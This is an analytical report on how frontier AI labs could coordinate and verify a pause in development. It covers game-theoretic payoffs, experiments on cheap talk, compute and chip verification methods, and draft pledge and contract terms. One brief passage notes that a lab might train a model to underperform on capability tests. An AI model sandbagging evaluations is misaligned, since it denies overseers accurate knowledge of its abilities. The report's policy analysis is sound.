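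- it is more confident that the other will cooperate;
- both gain more from cooperating;
- it loses less by cooperating alone;
- it gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation;
- both suffer more if neither cooperates.

In an illustrative example of this method applied to a pause, two labs each get 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The pausing lab detects this cheating with probability d, in which case both race and each gets 2.

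If its rival pauses, a lab gets 4 by pausing. By racing it gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it does not, which averages 5 − 3d. If its rival races, a lab gets an average of 2d by pausing and 2 by racing. Let p be the probability, in the lab's own judgement, that its rival will pause. Pausing then pays if

4p + 2d(1 − p) > (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to

p > 2(1 − d)/(1 + d).

| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
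|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Racing while the other pauses | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Pausing while the other races | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two labs: how likely the other must be to pause | No belief suffices | More than 2/3 | More than 2/9 |
| Five labs: how likely each other lab must be to pause | No belief suffices | About 90% | About 69% |

Without detection, a lab would pause only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The labs are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would pause even if it were certain that the other would. Once d passes one third, a lab that is sure its rival will pause prefers to pause too, so the labs are in an assurance game. Better detection then steadily lowers the trust they need. At d = 0.6, a lab should pause if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely to pause than not.

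Detection therefore reduces both what a lab can gain by cheating and what an honest lab loses if its rival cheats. It can also raise trust indirectly, because each lab knows that the other has less to gain by cheating. Even a method that caught only half of all cheating would turn this particular prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although the labs would still need a good deal of confidence in each other.

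More labs make the problem harder. Suppose there are five, each decides independently, and a single holdout is enough to spoil the pause. At d = 0.5, a lab should join only if the chance that all four others will pause exceeds two thirds. Each of the four must then be about 90% likely to pause, since 0.9⁴ is roughly two thirds. At d = 0.8, each must be about 69% likely to pause. A lab that thought each rival was 80% likely to pause would estimate only a 41% chance that all four would, so it should join at d = 0.8 but not at d = 0.5.

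Assuming that the labs decide independently probably makes the example too pessimistic. An alarming accident, or one lab's public decision to stop, could move several labs at once, making a pause by all of them more likely than the product of their individual chances. Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. It ignores false alarms, which could end a pause that every lab was keeping. It also assumes that an honest lab can resume racing without having lost ground, but a cheat might have gained months before anyone noticed.

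In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new system, some time after developing it. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds. At some moderate levels of risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit. Labs already create such a delay by using unreleased models internally.

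Labs that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach and reward good behaviour, which should help them cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason, but they warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single encounter. If recursive self-improvement could turn a few months' head start into a permanent lead, a lab would have little reason to fear later punishment.

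Some rivals may also be unwilling to stop on any terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a separate model in which each firm may suspect that the other is a type that never stops. If the firms mostly trust each other to be rational, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. It also helps if each firm can quickly see that the other has stopped, because the first to stop can then expect a response. A lab that regards even one competitor as reckless lacks this trust, even if the others have good intentions.

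### Is it enough to say "I would if you would"?

Talking may not be enough to raise the labs' confidence in each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a listener learns nothing from talk of this kind, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reproduces his example. Two players get 9 each if both take a risk and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. Players who have already decided to play safe still want their partners to take the risk, because they then get 8 instead of 7. So players will promise to take the risk whether or not they mean it, and an agreement to do so "conveys no information about what the players will do".

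The worked example has the same incentive. At d = 0.5, a lab that intends to race gets 3.5 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it benefits from convincing its rival that it will pause. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would still help. If a speaker expects the listener to believe a promise to cooperate and to cooperate in return, the speaker does best by keeping the promise. Both arguments are logically consistent, and which one is right depends on what people believe about each other, so economists have run experiments to find out.

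In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players choose between a safe option worth 800 points, whatever the partner did, and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, according to Charness, no pairs reached the better outcome when neither player could send a message, 53% did when one player could announce an intention, and 90% did when both could. But because the safe option paid the same either way, a player who meant to choose it had no reason to mislead the partner. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply to this game, though it does apply to the labs.

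Charness tested games in which the objection does apply. He recruited 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students, and changed their partners between rounds. In the main version, one player in each pair filled in a slip that read "I intend to play" followed by a choice, and then both players chose. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages, depending on the game. In one of these games, a player had to be at least two thirds sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating was the better choice, as in the two-lab example at d = 0.5. The slips raised joint cooperation in that game from 21% to 84%.

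Other experiments were less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages in a game of Aumann's type. Charness reports that players announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. Even when both had announced it, they followed through only half the time, compared with 96% in a repeat of the game Cooper and colleagues used. Ellingsen and Östling review these studies in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* and find that talking consistently improves coordination, though the size of the improvement varies widely. Aumann was wrong to expect talking to have no effect, but it would be rash to rely on a promise from someone who would gain from making a false one.

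Charness also had players exchange messages in a prisoner's dilemma. They promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative. Most people promised to cooperate in both games, so it may be hard to tell from the labs' statements which game they are in. In another version, senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and their behaviour came closer to what Aumann predicted. Similarly, the labs were already racing when they made their statements, although a lab can reconsider its choice at any time.

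The players in these experiments also promised more than the labs have. They said what they would do, whereas a lab that makes a conditional pledge says only what it would do if others paused. If two labs make such pledges, they keep them by pausing together, but also if neither ever pauses. Each lab can learn from these pledges that the other is open to a pause, but neither has said that it will start one.

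Larger groups find it harder to cooperate than pairs. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each person's pay depended on their own number and the lowest number anyone chose. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reproduces the payoffs. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. Over ten rounds, the groups quickly fell to the worst outcome, with people choosing 1. Pairs who kept the same partner reached the best outcome, but pairs whose partners kept changing did not.

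In one variation, the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than everyone else, and groups soon reached 7. When the penalty returned, cooperation collapsed again, even though the groups had just seen it work. This suggests that if labs completed a short pause when they had little to lose, that success would not guarantee a longer pause later, when pausing alone was riskier.

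There are only a handful of frontier labs, but later experimenters saw the same collapse in some groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups can usually talk, watch each other and learn from repeated dealings. They also cite Roberto Weber, who found that a small group could establish cooperation and keep it while growing slowly, if newcomers knew the group's history. A pause might similarly start with two or three labs, if they could accept leaving the others out at first.

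The research that Ellingsen and Östling review suggests that talk can get even large groups to coordinate, but only if every member sends a message and everyone knows what the others have said. By December 2026, several frontier labs had made no offer to join a pause, so the labs had not met this condition. The comparison between labs and the students in these experiments is loose. Labs know far more about their rivals than anonymous players do, which may help, but the players all saw the same table of payoffs, while the labs disagree about how dangerous AI is.

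### Who pays for the means of checking?

If talk is not enough, the labs need a way to check on each other, but building one creates a similar problem. A working verification system would benefit every lab that wanted a pause, including those that contributed nothing to it, so each lab can hope that someone else will build it. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because the labs would be free-riding on the solution to the original problem.

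In the worked example, if five labs went from all racing to all pausing, each would gain 2, for a total of 10. Suppose a verification system that cost 3 would bring this about. The labs together would gain far more than they spent, but no lab would pay the whole cost for its own gain of 2. If the system cost 1, it would be worth building for any one lab alone, but each would still prefer that another lab build it, and they might all wait. In practice, the private reward is smaller because no lab can be sure that its spending will lead to a pause. If a lab's contribution raised the chance of a pause by 20 percentage points, it would be worth only 0.4 to that lab.

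Askell and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that companies should be willing to invest in ways of cooperating to the extent that this makes them more likely to share in the gains. A lab that wants a pause therefore has a selfish reason to contribute something, though less than would be best for all the labs. Building verification is also less risky than pausing alone, because a lab can keep developing its models while it does the work. The fear of being overtaken explains why a lab might refuse to stop first, but it is a weaker excuse for not helping to build verification.

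However, the main burden may be disclosure rather than money. A lab has to let outsiders see things it would rather keep secret, and it gains little if its rivals do not do the same. If only one lab in the two-lab example opens itself to inspection, its rival can still cheat undetected. When the open lab pauses, the rival still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing too, so it races. One lab's openness may encourage others to follow, and it would do more good if the labs were in an assurance game from the start. But if they begin in a prisoner's dilemma, a pause requires both to be open. A single lab cannot complete the inspection system, however much it spends, because its rivals must agree to use it and trust the results.

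Companies have sometimes overcome problems of this kind. The American nuclear power industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme for regulating itself, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose penalties. A government can also make every company contribute, so that none is tempted to let the others pay. It therefore made sense for the employees' letter of July 2026 to ask the US government to support work that no single lab had enough reason to fund. But a lab could endorse that request without contributing anything itself.

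## How could one lab check that another has stopped?

An inspector visiting a rival's data centre has to know what the rival promised not to do. Some promises are much easier to check than others, so the labs would have to choose what to limit before choosing cameras, meters or software to monitor it.

Anthropic pointed out in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. It therefore thought that even detecting signs of a breach, a lower standard than verification, would be harder than with other technologies.

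### What would the labs limit?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the employees' July letter, compares several limits that a government could impose. The simplest is a full pause, in which companies use compute only for inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Labs could still make some progress by finding cheaper ways to run their models or by stockpiling training data for later.

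A looser rule would divide up a lab's total compute. The lab might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore have labs publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on the safety share, so that any capability research done there would also help their rivals. Labs would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise they could use the customers' share to prepare the next model.

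A government could instead limit which models labs use for AI research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would directly target recursive self-improvement, but an auditor would have to look at what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

The group's ideal is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would end in catastrophe, and the government would cap it, perhaps at 1% a month. Unlike the other limits, which reward a company only for working more slowly, this one would reward it for working more safely. But the estimates would depend on judgement, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

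Training compute is easier to count. It is the basis of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

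The researchers would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A lab might also train a model to do badly on capability tests. These problems apply to Amodei's November proposals, which favoured capability thresholds over compute caps. Capability is closer to what people fear, but a rival could more easily trust a count of operations than a test score.

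### What would an inspector have to establish?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that an inspector would need to confirm:

- The lab really did the computing work it declared.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The lab's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The lab has no hidden data centres.

An inspector could ignore small experiments, because the concern is work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A lab that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim was hardest to check, so perfect records from every known data centre would give little assurance if the lab could train a model somewhere else.

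### Finding the chips

A chip registry is a list of who owns which AI chips and where they are. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The registry would record the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

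Inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre and check a random sample later. This would miss chips that companies had already bought, and it would be harder in China, which has its own supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, argue that tracking new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

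Software could help confirm where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that export officials could adopt, in which trusted servers send a chip a message and time its reply. The paper rates this check as not invasive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The test gives no information about what the chip is computing, or about chips that never reply.

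Satellites and power records are better at finding data centres than at showing what happens inside them. According to the draft agreement, sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000 chips, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to other methods, because a determined state could disguise a site. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but it may be busy serving customers.

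### Going inside

On-site inspection is the most widely proposed method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published plans for verifying AI agreements and finds that seven use on-site inspectors, while four use mechanisms built into the chips. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, look at the cabling and check that nobody has tampered with cameras or seals. They can also confirm that chips are switched off if the agreement requires it.

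Inspectors cannot tell from a running chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The draft agreement would therefore require labs to hand over their training code and data for review before any run above 10²² operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and they could not remove data or storage devices.

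### Checking the work itself

An inspector can find out what a chip has been doing by repeating some of its work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The lab also keeps records of the data, code and settings that produced each snapshot. Later, an inspector retrieves a snapshot and asks the lab to prove that its declared training could have produced that snapshot.

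In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspector picks random segments of the training record and reruns them on trusted computers. If the lab has told the truth, each segment should end with roughly the weights the lab reported. They may not match exactly because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the work. If a lab had falsified 5% of the segments, an inspector who re-ran 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. In a record of 1,000 segments, that would mean repeating 6% of the work. This assumes that every false segment fails when re-run. But a lab might be able to construct a record that passes without doing the work, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this.

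Re-computation also cannot detect work that the lab left out of its records. To find such work, an inspector could measure the chips' total computation and check whether the declared work accounts for it. For example, sensors could record the chips' power use, and the inspector could look for electricity use or running time beyond what the declared work required.

The accounts would have to be accurate to enforce a low limit. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a 4% error could hide a banned run of 10²⁴ operations. A run that kept most of those chips busy for months would leave a much larger gap. This accounting is therefore better suited to pausing the frontier than to stopping every training run that might someday be dangerous.

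Network taps would give a closer view by copying a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, which an inspector could compare with what the declared work should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for both sides to check later. But Baker and colleagues found that tapping all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the connecting hardware. Taps placed further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less, and an inspector could not use encrypted traffic without the keys.

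The parties could also restrict the connections between chips instead of monitoring them. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Slow cables between groups of chips could therefore let a lab run models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the lab's code, and customers could keep using existing models. However, researchers are learning to train models across distant data centres with slower connections, which could undermine this approach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that such training will soon lose little efficiency, so that its proposals would still work if that happened.

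### Chips that report on themselves

Manufacturers could also build verification into the chips. Secure boot, already common in some form, is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of each job, showing which code and data produced which model. A stronger version would block jobs that broke the rules, or slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new licence. Some proposals for "hardware-enabled guarantees" would instead put similar controls in a sealed case around the chips.

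Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of the work, and a chip that enforced the rules would do so even in a hidden data centre. But these features would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and wanted to defeat them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in this kind of security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia is estimated to have shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

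Whoever issues a licence that can disable a chip could use it to shut down a rival. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring several of them to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each party could license its own chips while the others watched, which would make hidden chips easier to notice without giving any party control over another's chips.

### Asking the people who would know

A large secret training run needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. The paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and the one on Google's first Gemini models listed 1,254. Inspectors could interview such staff, and a whistleblower programme could give them regular private meetings with inspectors, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the lab's cooperation.

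These methods need little new technology, and they make the technical checks harder to defeat, because tampering with a meter or a chip also takes people. But it is hard to know how well they would work, since a lab might confine its cheating to a small, loyal team. That team can shrink as AI takes over more of the work. If AI writes most of a lab's code, few engineers would need to know what a secret project was for. Staff would still have to build and maintain the data centre, which is one reason to interview technicians as well as researchers.

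### Where the checks break down

Limits on compute become less effective as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If progress continued at that rate, then two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days, and two years after that in nine days. A single discovery can also reduce the number suddenly. They report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

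The parties could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This restriction would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a few people can test an idea with common equipment. The researchers suggest interviews, checks on where specialists work, and auditors inside organisations that used to do such research. The problem is less severe for a pause of months rather than decades, because labs would have less time to find methods that made small clusters dangerous.

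Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use as models have improved. According to the draft, it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. The draft added that, as of August 2025, existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models now do much of the labs' engineering, so a lab could stop training while thousands of copies of its latest model worked out how to train the next one.

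Labs already use software to scan requests to their models for signs of weapons work, and they could scan for signs of AI research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that adding this scan would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the software had checked every request would be very difficult. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

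The information that would prove a lab's honesty is often what its rivals would most like to steal. To protect it, the lab could keep its code and weights in a secure computer room, where inspectors' software would test them and report only a pass or fail. To stop the lab from swapping in different files, its data centre would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that matches the original data without revealing it. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build and guard such a facility together, so that neither could see the other's data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) later argued that such tools could make rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets.

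The UK AI Security Institute has already tried a small version of this idea, using protected chips to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But the participants wanted the pilot to succeed and were not trying to break the protection. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could get around the security of today's chips.

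If a state refuses to admit inspectors, no device inside its data centres can help. Other countries could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements, but they would still need intelligence to learn what the state was doing. Even states that cooperate may want to keep inspectors away from military computers. The draft agreement would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, though its researchers admit that other parties might think this unfair. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

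### What could be ready, and when?

Published estimates of lead times vary with the method and with how hard the other side might try to cheat. In the table, the estimates for devices outside the chips and for the whole system come from Harack and colleagues. The others come from the draft agreement and its notes, which take the development time for secure chip features from a 2024 study.

| Task | Estimated time |
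|---|---|
| Find the largest data centres | Days or weeks |
| Register the larger clusters and move them to declared sites | 120 days, the draft's deadline |
| Design, build and install devices outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months |
| Develop secure monitoring features for chips | Two to five years, or months for weaker versions |
| Fit those features to chips already under tracking | A further one to two years |
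| Verify rules on data-centre computing as a whole | A few years of serious effort |

American labs could use some methods immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a pause "with essentially no further preparation", relying on embedded evaluators who could see how each company used its compute. With severe enough penalties for cheating, interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but the two assessments are compatible because they were considering agreements between states. A government might persuade a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab to lie together, while an American lab would have to deceive suppliers and auditors who had their own reasons to tell the truth.

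Cloud companies' records could therefore be useful evidence within the United States, at least for labs that rent their compute. Google makes many of its own chips and runs its own data centres, so its rivals would want an outsider to check its records. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules, but it thinks an agreement between companies might be enough for some of the rules. Without government enforcement, a lab that wanted to cheat could end the evaluators' access and face only its rivals' suspicion.

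These domestic checks would not have to be perfect. In the earlier two-lab example, a check that caught half of all cheating made pausing worthwhile for a lab that thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to pause. Three independent checks that each caught half would together catch 87.5%, and that threshold would fall to about 13%. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a small team that avoided whistleblowers would probably also get through interviews undetected. Nobody has measured how often any of these checks would catch a lab that was trying to cheat, so the labs would have to guess.

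A pause among American labs would also last only a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take around six months.

Methods that could convince a rival state need perhaps one to three years of engineering. They include network taps, re-computation of large workloads, and changes that would restrict existing data centres to inference. By summer 2026, work on them had reached small trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100s, while a government-funded team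 tries to defeat the methods and publishes its findings, including failures.

A data centre with 100,000 chips is far larger than a rack. Accurate monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, though one per rack would be enough if the parties could accept larger errors. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers build and pilot the tools, then have expert attackers test them before manufacturing them in quantity. They found that most of the specific problems had received little or no research by early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of hardware controls and planned to spend a further $2 million to $10 million on related mechanisms. Those sums are far smaller than the cost of replacing the chips, so lack of money had probably slowed the early research more than any technical obstacle.

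Some checks would need a treaty no matter how good the equipment became. No company can send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host government's consent, follow chips through factories in several countries, or require a rival state to declare its clusters. Governments would also have to agree on who would build and guard a shared facility for testing secret code, and where it would be.

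If governments agreed to pause before the verification equipment was ready, they could still switch chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, because it would end the income from running existing models and so make restraint much more expensive. The AI Futures Project thinks an unprepared international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. The draft agreement would also require switching off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. Better verification would let people keep using today's models during a pause.

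## What kind of agreement could start a pause, and would it be legal?

Even with good verification equipment, the labs would have to settle who takes part in a pause, when everyone stops, and who decides whether somebody has cheated. Some terms would give a lab much more assurance than others. The legal risks also depend on the terms, because American competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

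### An offer that rivals could accept

One lab could begin by itself. Anthropic's June offer named no companies and left the details of proof open, but a lab could publish a conditional pledge that supplied both. It would lose no ground by doing so, because it would keep working until the others joined. An illustrative pledge might have six clauses:

| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Participants | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. |
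| Trigger | Thirty days after the last of the five publishes this pledge, all five stop training runs above 10²⁵ operations and stop using models less than nine months old for AI research. |
| Proof | Embedded evaluators from two outside organisations inspect each lab's compute records and report every two weeks. A lab that cuts off their access counts as having resumed. |
| Judge | Three people with no financial ties to the labs settle any dispute within seven days. |
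| Exit | The pause ends after six months unless all five renew it, or earlier if the judges find that an outside lab has overtaken them. |
| Breach | A lab that the judges find in breach loses a deposit, and the other four may resume. |

Because the sample pledge names five labs, anyone can tell when the last of them has joined. The list leaves out Chinese developers, although Anthropic's June essay asked for labs in several countries. Adding DeepSeek or Alibaba would make the pause more complete, but either could then prevent it by not joining. The pledge instead lets the five start without them and resume if an outsider gets ahead. Estimates of how long China would need to catch up range from about six months to a year, so a six-month pause might end before China caught up.

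The trigger prevents the labs from keeping their pledges by waiting for each other. The last lab's signature sets a date for all of them to stop, so nobody has to go first. The labs could choose a different trigger, such as a model failing a safety test, which would let them keep working until they had a specific reason to pause. They would then have to agree beforehand on the test and on what counted as failing it.

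The judges would have to settle questions the drafters didn't foresee, such as whether fifty small training runs on the same model count as one large one. The fixed end date should make labs less afraid to join the pause. However, each lab would probably spend the last few weeks preparing to restart, and might end the pause with better data and training plans than it had at the start.

The deposit makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two labs, a lab caught racing against a paused rival also loses a deposit worth 2, which is what each lab gains when both pause instead of racing. Racing against a paused rival then pays 5 − 5d on average instead of 5 − 3d, and a lab should pause if

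p > 2(1 − d)/(1 + 3d).

If checks catch half of all cheating (d = 0.5), the confidence a lab needs in its rival falls from two thirds to 40%. If the checks caught nobody, a deposit of any size would be useless. Someone would also need to hold the money and have the right to keep it, so the deposit clause would turn five parallel announcements into something close to a contract.

By December 2026 no lab had published terms this specific. For a lab that never wanted to pause, publishing them would be riskier than writing that it "expects" to slow down, because its rivals might accept. The risk would still be small if the lab felt sure that at least one rival would refuse.

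### Promises that bind only when enough people make them

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Many crowdfunding websites use one, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target. The sample pledge is an assurance contract that takes effect only if all five labs sign.

All five labs could want the pause and still not sign such a contract, because signing means paying lawyers, negotiating with evaluators and perhaps going to court. In the earlier payoffs, each lab gets 2 if they all race and 4 if they all pause. A lab that refuses to sign blocks the pause and gets 2. If verification is good enough for the signatories to keep their word, a lab that signs gets 4 if all the others sign and 2 otherwise, so before costs it is no worse off than if it had refused. But if signing costs 0.1, a lab that expects another to refuse would get 1.9 by signing and 2 by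 refusing.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998): the organiser pays the signers a bonus if too few people sign. With a bonus of 0.2, a lab that signed would get 2.1 if the contract failed and 3.9 if it succeeded, so signing would be better than refusing, whatever the other labs did. Every lab that wanted the pause should therefore sign, and the organiser should never have to pay.

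Only a very rich organiser, perhaps a government, could offer a bonus large enough to interest companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The scheme also fails if even one lab prefers racing to a joint pause, since that lab would refuse and the organiser would owe money to the other four. Still, the refusal would reveal which lab did not want to stop on terms the rest had accepted, which the labs' statements have not revealed.

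A lower target would be easier to reach. If each of five labs were 80% likely to sign, independently of the others, all five would sign about 33% of the time, but at least four would sign about 74% of the time. However, a contract that needs only four signers lets the fifth lab keep developing while the others pause, and each lab would like to be the fifth. A target of four makes sense only if the others can tolerate one holdout, for example because it is far behind.

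### A pledge by the researchers

A proposal from May 2026 would apply the same idea to researchers rather than companies. Each researcher would confidentially promise to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier labs promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so signatories could see how close they were to the target. The proposal was modeled on a moratorium in biology, where scientists agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

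The researchers could walk out without their employers' agreement. Even a failed attempt would show how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which the employees' letter of July 2026 did not ask of anyone. But a rival could not rely on a walkout to hold a company back, because the remaining staff could carry on. AI also now does a growing share of the research, so a walkout would slow the labs less than it once would have.

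Signatories might also lose their jobs. Those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China could face consequences beyond dismissal. The proposal also had no way to confirm that signatories worked at the labs without some risk of exposing them.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that evidence of danger should trigger a pause. Under their plan, testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar ones. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research from publication. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.

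During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that started the pause, so a model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it originally failed.

They leave two difficult questions open: how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause after finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but the labs would still have to agree on what was sufficient. Similarity might depend on the models' design, size, training data or compute. Under a narrow definition, a rival could carry on after a few changes to its model, while under a broad one, a single failure could stop all frontier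 development.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes the labs comply:

- Under voluntary pausing, labs publish their test results, and each decides for itself whether to stop. Only public pressure and whistleblowers hold them to it.
- Under a pausing agreement, the labs sign a contract to commission outside tests, report failures to each other and stop. They monitor one another, an arbitrator settles disputes, and a lab that breaks the contract pays a penalty.
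- With a mutual auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body. The auditor runs the tests, tells the other labs when a model fails, and decides when work can resume.
- Under a legal requirement, a regulator does the notifying and enforcing. It can investigate, impose fines and decide when the pause ends, with advice from the auditor.

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other option to voluntary pausing, which gives a lab almost no assurance that its rivals will follow. A contract is better, but a lab could still decide that racing was worth the penalty. They favour the mutual auditor as a good compromise between what would help society and what labs might accept. An auditor would apply the same tests to every lab and would have less reason than a lab to pass a dangerous model. It could not find a model that a lab had trained in secret, so the labs would still need checks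 on their compute. Alaga and Schuett also consider letting each lab hire its own auditor, but warn that a lab that had fallen behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up.

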